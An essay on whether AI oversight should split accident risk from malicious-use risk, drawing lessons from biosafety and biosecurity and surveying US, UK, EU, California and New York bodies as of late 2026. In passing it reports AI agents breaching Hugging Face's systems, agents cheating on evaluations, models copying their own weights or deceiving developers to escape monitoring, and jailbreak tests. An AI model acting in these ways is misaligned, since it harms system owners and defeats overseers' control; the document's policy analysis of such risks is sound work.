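# Should AI oversight separate accident risk from malicious-actor risk? Lessons from biosafety and biosecurity

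## Accident risk, misuse risk and what separating them would mean

AI oversight means setting rules for artificial intelligence, checking whether developers and users follow them, and acting when they do not. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can do harm in two different ways. A model can fail by giving wrong advice, breaking something, or pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. It can also work as its developers built it, but for a person who wants to hurt someone. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, referred to both when he said that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI, "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

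Separating oversight of AI accidents from oversight of malicious use would mean giving them to bodies with different mandates, staff, budgets and powers, instead of to one institution. Laboratories that study dangerous microbes pose both kinds of risk, since they can leak the microbes by mistake or lose them to a thief. For about fifty years, governments have tried different ways of dividing the work of preventing these harms.

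### Two risks and four cases

Accident risk is the risk of unintended harm from error, malfunction or a system pursuing the wrong goal. Misuse risk, or malicious-actor risk, is the risk that people will use, steal or sabotage a technology to cause harm. Dividing AI risks into these two categories was already the prevailing practice when Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Their definition of misuse is slightly wider because it includes any unethical use, but they also treat malice as the clearest case.

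Laboratories have been the source of both accidents and deliberate misuse. In September 2003 the SARS virus escaped from a high-containment laboratory in Singapore. The Sunshine Project and Third World Network noted in *Biosafety, Biosecurity and Bioweapons* (2003) that the escape drew public attention to the World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory safety manual. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and politicians, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The attacks made governments think harder about what SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls "the threat from inside".

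A recent AI accident occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), traces the breach to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes ongoing misuse by criminal groups and attackers with links to states, who are actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. Both cases involve breaking into computers and might look much the same to the victim at first, but no human wanted the break-in at Hugging Face.

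In laboratories, biosafety covers measures that prevent accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release, such as protective clothing and sealed cabinets. Biosecurity covers those that prevent theft, diversion, deliberate release and harmful use of knowledge about the agents, such as checks on the reliability of staff. Many measures serve both purposes. WHO, in its *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), lists access restrictions, inventories, training and incident reporting among them, and calls the two fields inseparable. Biorisk management treats both in one system.

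Biosafety and biosecurity do not correspond exactly to accident risk and misuse risk. WHO counts accidental loss and accidental unauthorized access as biosecurity problems, so a technician who misplaces a vial has created a biosecurity problem. An agency responsible for biosecurity would therefore spend part of its time on accidents, even if it was set up to deal with misuse.

### One word or two

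English has separate words for safety and security, so English speakers may overrate how natural the split is. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both, as Qi, Huang and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). At a seminar described in the Carnegie Endowment's *New Trends in Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2012), an American and a Chinese participant explained that people often confuse the two fields in Chinese because *he anquan* frequently serves for both. Spanish speakers use *bioseguridad* for both biosafety and biosecurity. UN translators have distinguished the two in French, though the Sunshine Project and Third World Network thought that French had the same problem. The French version of a 2008 paper by the Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit, *Sécurité et sûreté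 biologiques*, uses *sécurité* for the safety of laboratory work and *sûreté* for the security of pathogens, the reverse of what an English reader would guess.

People disagree about whether the vocabulary matters. The Sunshine Project and Third World Network saw little conceptual need to distinguish biosafety from biosecurity and wanted one framework for agriculture, health, the environment and disarmament. Qi and colleagues also want risk management to cover both risks, but they think negotiators need the distinction. When American officials considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries, they could often share safety techniques more easily, because details of security measures might expose weaknesses in their own systems. To share one and withhold the other, they had to define the difference precisely in every language used in the negotiations.

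People who share a language can still use the same terms differently. In *Separated by a Common Language*, Andersson, Tomuzia and colleagues (2013) built a database of 683 terms used in preparing for bioterrorism. One glossary defines "threat" as an intent and capacity to do harm, while another defines it as the likelihood of any harmful event, whether or not anyone intends it. Andersson and colleagues doubted that a standard vocabulary would ever settle such differences and recommended that officials learn to expect them.

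AI specialists also define "safety" and "security" inconsistently. Qi and colleagues describe safety as preventing harm that a system does to the world, and security as protecting the system itself from hostile outsiders. By that definition, a swindler who gets a chatbot to write a persuasive letter has not attacked the system, so an "AI security" agency might protect the model from thieves and leave the swindler to somebody else. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead distinguish the two by intent, and give the example of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but can be hacked remotely. Accident risk and misuse risk also differ by intent, so the swindler belongs under misuse whether or not anyone tampered with the chatbot.

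### Why analysts treat accidents and attacks differently

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation observes that people who work on nuclear plant safety face no "enemy". Without an enemy, known faults tend to recur at a fairly steady rate, so an analyst can count past failures, estimate the probability of another and multiply it by the harm it would cause.

Suppose a flaw makes an AI system fail at random once in every million uses, and people use the system 10 million times a day. The developer should expect about 10 failures a day, scattered among users. If an average failure costs $1,000, the flaw costs about $10,000 a day, which the developer can compare with the price of a repair. A repair that cuts the failure rate to one in ten million reduces the expected number to one a day.

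Now suppose an attacker learns which input triggers the flaw. Qi and colleagues write that if a failure happens by chance one time in a million, an attacker who controls the trigger can make it happen every time. The attacker needs only one use, rather than 10 million, and can choose the target and the moment when failure would do the most damage. The developer can't estimate that loss from the $1,000 average. The repair cut random failures by nine-tenths, but unless it removed the trigger, the attacker still succeeds every time.

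Engineers treat accidents and attacks as different mathematical problems. To reduce accidents, they minimize the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to receive. To resist attacks, they minimize the largest loss an adversary can cause by choosing the input, which is called a minimax problem. A system with a very low average loss can still have a very high maximum loss.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to check whether noise has altered the message. This works well against noise but fails completely against an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. The remedy is a code that depends on a secret key the attacker lacks, rather than more checksums.

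WHO defines the likelihood of a biosecurity incident as the possibility that a particular actor would choose a tactic and succeed in exploiting a particular weakness. This definition doesn't include past frequencies. To apply it, an assessor has to ask who might want the material, how they would go about getting it and what would stop them.

Accident risk and misuse risk call for different standards of evidence. Among security researchers, a single successful attack can be enough to discredit a defense. Qi and colleagues warn against applying that standard to accidents, since a filter that a determined user can get around may still prevent much accidental harm. The opposite mistake is to take a low failure rate in ordinary use as proof that a system will withstand attack.

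This contrast has limits. Accident rates stay steady only when the system and its surroundings do, and developers replace frontier models often. Nobody has frequency data on loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it. Some misuse is also common enough to count in principle. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams and fraud as well documented, although systematic data on their prevalence are still scarce. In biology, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less severe, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. A single overseer with one budget would have to weigh many losses that it can roughly estimate against a few that it cannot.

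### What the two categories leave out

Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept both categories but argue that they are not enough. The categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the engineer who made the mistake or the person who abused the tool, but the chain is often much longer. They call the missing part "structure", meaning the environment and incentives in which people act.

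Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. Historians still dispute how much this mattered, but if the account is right, the railways helped cause a catastrophe even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI could similarly destabilize nuclear deterrence. If it improved data analysis enough for one state to find another's hidden missiles, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system were used in the fighting.

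Structural pressures can also contribute to an ordinary accident. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. For such cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether the danger would fall much if one person had behaved differently. If not, they suggest, it is more useful to ask what made an accident so likely than what triggered it.

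This is a serious point for the design of institutions, though it does not obviously call for a third agency. The Uber crash was still an accident, and an accident investigator with the power to ask about budgets and careers could have found its structural cause. The deterrence case is harder because it has no faulty product and no culprit, so neither an accident agency nor a misuse agency would have a clear reason to investigate.

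Intent is also a matter of degree. A commenter on the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk) suggested that much of the danger may come from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, another participant, replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Under the definitions above, negligent harm counts as accident risk because nobody intended it, but a negligent company may need punishment as well as advice. GovAI also describes "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, whose intentions are benign or ambiguous and who work at the margins of the usual rules.

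The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, has three categories too. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI as follows:

- Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks come from widespread deployment, and cover effects on the labor market and on people's ability to make their own choices.

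Systemic risk overlaps only partly with structural risk. It includes some of AI's effects on society, but the assessment lists the pressures society puts on AI developers, which were the problem at Uber, separately among the obstacles to managing risk.

### Four arrangements and the powers they divide

Institutions can separate accident risk from misuse risk to different degrees. Suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in its model. Accident specialists may want the details published so that other developers can check for the same flaw, while attack specialists may want them kept secret until everyone has a fix. Lin and colleagues describe the general tension, which is that openness helps people find and fix faults but can also reveal weaknesses to attackers. Governments could arrange oversight in four ways, and the disagreement would be settled in a different place under each.

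1. With separate agencies, one body handles accident risk and another handles misuse risk. Each could give the developer its own order, and only someone above both, such as a minister or a court, could resolve a conflict.
2. In one agency with separate divisions, the specialists work apart but answer to one director, who decides about the flaw and splits a common budget.
3. Under one rulebook with several enforcers, lawmakers or a lead body settle the policy on disclosure once, for both risks, and several agencies apply it, perhaps unevenly.
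4. In one agency with one review, the same people weigh both risks in the same file and reach one decision.

For laboratories, WHO recommends something close to the single review. An institutional biosafety committee would examine biosafety and biosecurity together, and a national regulator would provide a second tier of oversight.

A government can also divide oversight by power: setting standards, inspecting for compliance before anything goes wrong, investigating what happened afterward, and punishing violations through fines, closure or prosecution. It could give each power to a different body, and each body could still deal with both accidents and misuse. The case for separating investigation from punishment is the clearest, because staff who fear prosecution have reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. Standards are harder to split by risk, because one rule on who may enter a laboratory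 or use a model affects both risks.

There are three positions on these choices. Some people favor separate institutions because they think accidents and attacks require such different expertise, methods and degrees of secrecy that one body would handle at least one of them badly. Others favor a single institution because they think the two risks share so many causes and remedies that dividing them would leave gaps and produce contradictory orders. A third group thinks a government should divide institutions by function, such as separating investigation from punishment, and have each body deal with both accidental and intentional harm.

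## Who oversees which AI risks at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, the European Union and two American states have put accident risk and misuse risk under the same rules, and a British institute studies both. The US federal government has assigned several agencies to misuse but none to loss of control.

### The American center with three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order changed little except the vocabulary. The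 new term keeps the old term's legal definition for now, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

Under the official mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is the AI industry's main federal contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for backdoors in adversary countries' systems and represents the United States abroad in opposing foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome.

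Loss of control is not on the list. Because the list is introduced by "such as," staff may still study it, and they have done some related work. The center's research blog has an entry on AI agents that cheat on evaluations without any user asking them to. But an optional subject is easier to drop than a required one, especially in an office with little money and no settled leadership.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported on November 8 in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

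Two former government officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let the White House soften or bury findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more funding. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

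The center has also stopped publishing its research. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out in June, but by August members of Congress were asking why its AI safety reports had stopped. Without published results, outsiders can't check the center's work on either risk, including whether it tests for accidents at all.

### Executive Order 14409

The main federal program for testing frontier AI belongs to other agencies. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build the program within 60 days, in consultation with NIST and several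 White House offices.

The agencies first develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. After that period, the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defenses before the public release.

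Developers can refuse access, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of the benchmarking, since the order directs the NSA to assess models whether or not the companies take part. The order also rules out any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. A White House official said in August that the agencies had finished the framework on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

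Hacking ability matters for accidents as well as misuse, because a model that cannot break into computers cannot do so by mistake either. But the benchmark measures only capability, and the UN scientific panel found that capability was just one of the causes of the Hugging Face breach. A model with mediocre hacking skills and a strong tendency to ignore its instructions would fall below the threshold.

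The order's criminal provision has the same emphasis. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which presupposes intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order provided no new funding.

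The government can compel a developer to act. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In both cases, officials were worried about how people might use the model.

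### The cryptography request

In early December, according to a summary on the news site Digg, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate with it. The two companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

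On December 5 the companies responded with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

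The risk in this case was misuse, because the models had worked properly and produced good mathematics that a thief or a hostile government could use. The NSA had the expertise to notice the risk and acted on it, but it could only make requests, since Executive Order 14409 gives it no authority over what developers research. The companies decided who would see the results.

### Who in Washington is responsible for loss of control

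The closest thing to a federal rule on loss of control applies to the government's own AI. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The requirement doesn't cover the models that companies test in their own data centers or sell to other customers.

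For those, the White House turned to the companies. On September 29, after a summer in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Their commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their commitments, according to the AP's account on ABC News.

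Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its task is to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement did not give it responsibility for accidents or misuse. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff.

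Two of the four come from intelligence and defense, and none runs an agency that investigates technical accidents. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act against a developer that misled customers about an accident. That power protects consumers after a company has behaved badly, but it doesn't make the commission responsible for preventing loss of control. The White House has commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and the report might recommend who should be responsible.

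### One British institute for both risks

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The announcement emphasized the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and would not address free speech.

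"Security" in the new name evidently means protecting the public from people who use AI, rather than protecting AI systems from outsiders. The name describes only part of the institute's work. Its research agenda of May 2025 also includes AI systems that act autonomously, ways to control a model that may be working against its developers, and alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals people intend. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment.

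Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers both risks. To assess misuse, testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets a model to answer forbidden questions, in this case about biology. Finding one took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. To assess loss of control, they tested skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The success rate rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These tests measured ability under controlled conditions and did not estimate how likely a model is to try.

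The institute isn't a regulator, so it depends on agreements with developers for access to their models and cannot order a company to delay a release. The British case shows that one staff can study both accident and malicious-actor risk under a name that suggests only one of them, but it gives little evidence about how a single regulator would handle both.

### The European Union's single rulebook

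The EU has such an enforcer. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. The act's preamble lists intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" in the same sentence, as dangers those developers should consider.

A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its chapter on safety and security requires them to assess four risks for every such model:

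- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer writes one framework that covers all four and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under the chapter's security measures, the developer must guard against outsiders or employees stealing a model's weights, and against the model copying its own weights out of the company. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, whether a person stole the weights or the model moved them itself.

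Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the act apply whether or not a developer signs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is close to one agency with one review, one of the four arrangements described earlier. The office has held these powers for only four months, so it is too soon to tell whether its staff will give the two risks equal attention.

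### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The model must have done at least one of three things:

1. It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
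2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Helping to make a weapon is mostly a misuse risk, and evading control is an accident risk. The middle item, an attack by an unsupervised agent, could be either. A criminal might direct an agent to attack a bank and then leave it to run, or an agent might attack the bank while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The law covers both cases regardless of intent, so an official does not have to establish a motive before acting.

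California regulates accident risk and malicious-actor risk together. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing both, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. A separate official, the attorney general, can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

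The definition of an incident is narrower than the definition of risk. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The European code would give officials an earlier warning of stolen weights because it would require a report even if nobody were harmed.

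New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced the original threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries with a definition of catastrophic risk modeled on California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The choice of a financial regulator suggests that the state valued experience in supervising large companies more than expertise in either accident risk or malicious-actor risk.

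### Company frameworks

The frameworks that these laws require grew out of documents companies had already written for themselves, and the leading ones covered both risks together from early on. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, announced in 2023, addressed catastrophes caused by people who deliberately misuse a model, for example to make biological weapons, and by models that act on their own against their designers' intentions.

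The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. It lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens belongs in the first category, and monitoring a model's own actions belongs in the second. One internal group reviews the evidence for both and advises the company's leaders. This resembles a single agency with specialist divisions, except that the people in charge also have a commercial interest in the product.

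Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also covers misuse and misalignment, although its approach to misalignment is more tentative. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. So a company that chooses which risks to cover can leave out loss of control, much as the federal government has.

### Separated, merged or without an owner

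The table compares the public bodies. The bottom two rows describe state laws, and the powers in the New York row begin in January 2027.

| Body | Risks in its mandate | Powers | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; backdoors in foreign systems | Voluntary agreements and tests | Evaluations until mid-2026; none since, according to the AP |
| NSA, Treasury and CISA (US) | Cyber capabilities | Classified tests; the NSA director designates covered models; no licensing | Classified results, which agencies may share with developers and researchers |
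| Super Intelligence Force (US) | No specific risk | Coordinates federal agencies | Nothing specified |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime; also studies loss of control | Tests by agreement with developers | Research and reports on trends |
| AI Office (EU) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Demands information, evaluates and restricts models, imposes fines | Developers send it full reports and publish summaries where needed |
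| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California) | Weapons, unsupervised crimes, evading control | The office receives reports; the attorney general seeks penalties | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 |
| Department of Financial Services (New York) | Largely the same as California | Receives reports; the state can seek penalties | Annual report |

The EU has combined oversight of accident risk and malicious-actor risk most completely, because one office applies the same rules to both and can punish violations involving either. California and New York have combined the two in law, though mainly through disclosure and reporting duties. Britain has combined research on the two risks but has no regulator of frontier models for either.

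US intelligence and cybersecurity agencies handle AI misuse separately from other risks, but the federal government hasn't created a second institution for accidents, so its oversight isn't truly divided between the two. If a developer lost control of a model and nobody was hurt, neither CAISSI's mandate nor Executive Order 14409 would require the company to tell anyone. Federal practice therefore isn't evidence for or against giving accidents their own agency. It does show that a government can strengthen its defenses against misuse and leave out accidents without anyone having decided to do so.

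Some people in and outside Congress want to close the gap. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The coalition asked for binding federal standards and independent audits. Two days later, the American AI Security Act reached Congress. Mills says the bill has mandatory requirements, whereas the order is voluntary, but the bill gives no agency any authority unless Congress passes it.

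A separate draft from Senate negotiators would go further toward a single overseer. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty that broad could cover both accidents and misuse. But the talks had stalled by late September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

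The draft would also override state AI laws. If it ended California's and New York's reporting rules, the commerce secretary would need staff who understood loss of control as well as misuse, and CAISSI's current budget would not pay for many.

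## The case for separate institutions

Nobody appears to have made the full case for assigning AI accidents and AI misuse to separate institutions. Parts of it come from computer scientists who distinguish the two kinds of problem, economists who studied how workers divide their time, and a political scientist who studied how states share nuclear technology with rivals. The economists were not writing about AI, and the computer scientists want one framework to cover both risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes the opposite of separation, an enlarged successor to the American testing center that would lead federal work on large-scale AI risks.

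Still, other industries do divide the work, and the reasons they have for doing so may apply to AI.

### Different work under different conditions

Qi and colleagues describe two systems of governance in aviation. One sets standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, to prevent crashes and limit the harm when they happen. The other screens passengers and cargo, reinforces cockpit doors and puts armed officers on flights. Each needs its own resources and its own experts, because being able to find a crack in a turbine blade doesn't make an engineer better at spotting a hijacker.

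Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction in AI. Specialists in accidents train models to follow human intentions, test them in unusual conditions and build ways to shut them down. Specialists in attacks first identify an asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary could exploit, then add defenses such as encryption, access controls and checks for poisoned training data. AI systems need both kinds of work, and stronger security doesn't make up for poor safety. Lin and colleagues want regulation to reflect this, with safety rules that emphasize testing before release and security rules that require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans.

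Some American research funders already divide the field this way. Qi and colleagues point out that a National Science Foundation program on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such research through its own program.

All of this supports hiring two kinds of specialists, but they could work in the same institution. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend mixed teams of safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, lawyers and social scientists. The case for separate institutions also depends on showing that the two kinds of work require conditions that one institution can't easily provide at the same time.

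The most plausible conflict is between candor and secrecy. Nuclear power and aviation became safer partly because operators reported failures and near misses that others could learn from, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes attempts to design a similar system for AI. Such a system depends on companies being willing to describe their own mistakes. An agency that fights misuse needs staff with security clearances, intelligence about people who are trying to hide, and methods those people don't know about. In *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) named information management as an area that safety and security may have to handle differently. WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, put communication, transparency and confidentiality first on its list of points where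 the two fields meet in *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019). The same conflict arose in American laboratories under the rules for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold.

If a single agency handles both accidents and malicious use, a developer whose AI agent evaded its monitoring can't know whether the agency will use its report to warn other companies or pass it to prosecutors. The developer's lawyers may therefore write the shortest report the law allows. The developer would have less reason to withhold details if the accident staff worked for a separate agency with no prosecutors and no intelligence duties.

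The ways to influence companies also differ between accidents and misuse. Insurers can push a company to be careful by charging it more when it takes risks, but only for accidents, because people cannot buy insurance for attacks they commit on purpose. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts it, "Insurers will never replace the police." Lawsuits have a similar limit. Qi and colleagues explain that an American company could be liable if it released a model without safeguards and the model's failure hurt someone. If the company followed best practices and a user broke through the safeguards to do harm, a court might decide that the company did not cause the harm. An accident agency could therefore get some help from insurers and courts, while a misuse agency would have to rely more on investigators and police.

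*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that people measure safety against the risk a society will tolerate, but security against a policy written by the system's owner. A chatbot's filter could meet the security standard by blocking everything the developer set it to block, while the public still faced an intolerable risk from the way the model, the businesses that deploy it and its users interact. The paper argues that many AI frameworks and laws present evidence of security as evidence of safety. An agency responsible for both could make the same mistake. However, the paper's definition of safety includes foreseeable misuse, so an agency built on it would deal with many malicious users and would not be an accident agency in the sense used here.

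The best reply to this argument is that a single agency can keep its divisions separate. The accident division could receive reports through its own channel, and the law could bar it from passing them to the enforcement division without a court order. The British institute already has a team on criminal misuse and a program on alignment, but it is a weak test of this design because it can't punish anyone, so companies have less to fear from being frank with it.

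The US Food and Drug Administration is a better test because it has real power over companies. It already had a framework for managing the risks of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring this. Qi and colleagues use the case to argue that regulators must name security explicitly. The case shows that an agency used to dealing with accidents can overlook attackers for years, but also that lawmakers can fix the problem without creating a second agency.

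An internal barrier to sharing information depends on the law that enforces it, and separate agencies can share files too. Companies care about who could eventually read their reports, so they may be more candid with one agency that has a strong internal barrier than with two agencies that have agreed to exchange everything.

### Two tasks and one reward

Even an agency that can do both kinds of work may neglect one of them. The classic analysis of this problem, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), considers an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them.

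Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but are poor at measuring curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for high scores encourages the teacher to work harder, but also to take time from whatever the tests leave out. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to questions on a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

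In the simplest version of the model, the worker does one task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The best reward for each unit of measured work is:

reward = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ is the value to the employer of another hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one. The worker takes d hours from the second task for every hour added to the first. R is at least zero and grows as the measurement becomes less reliable and the worker more risk-averse.

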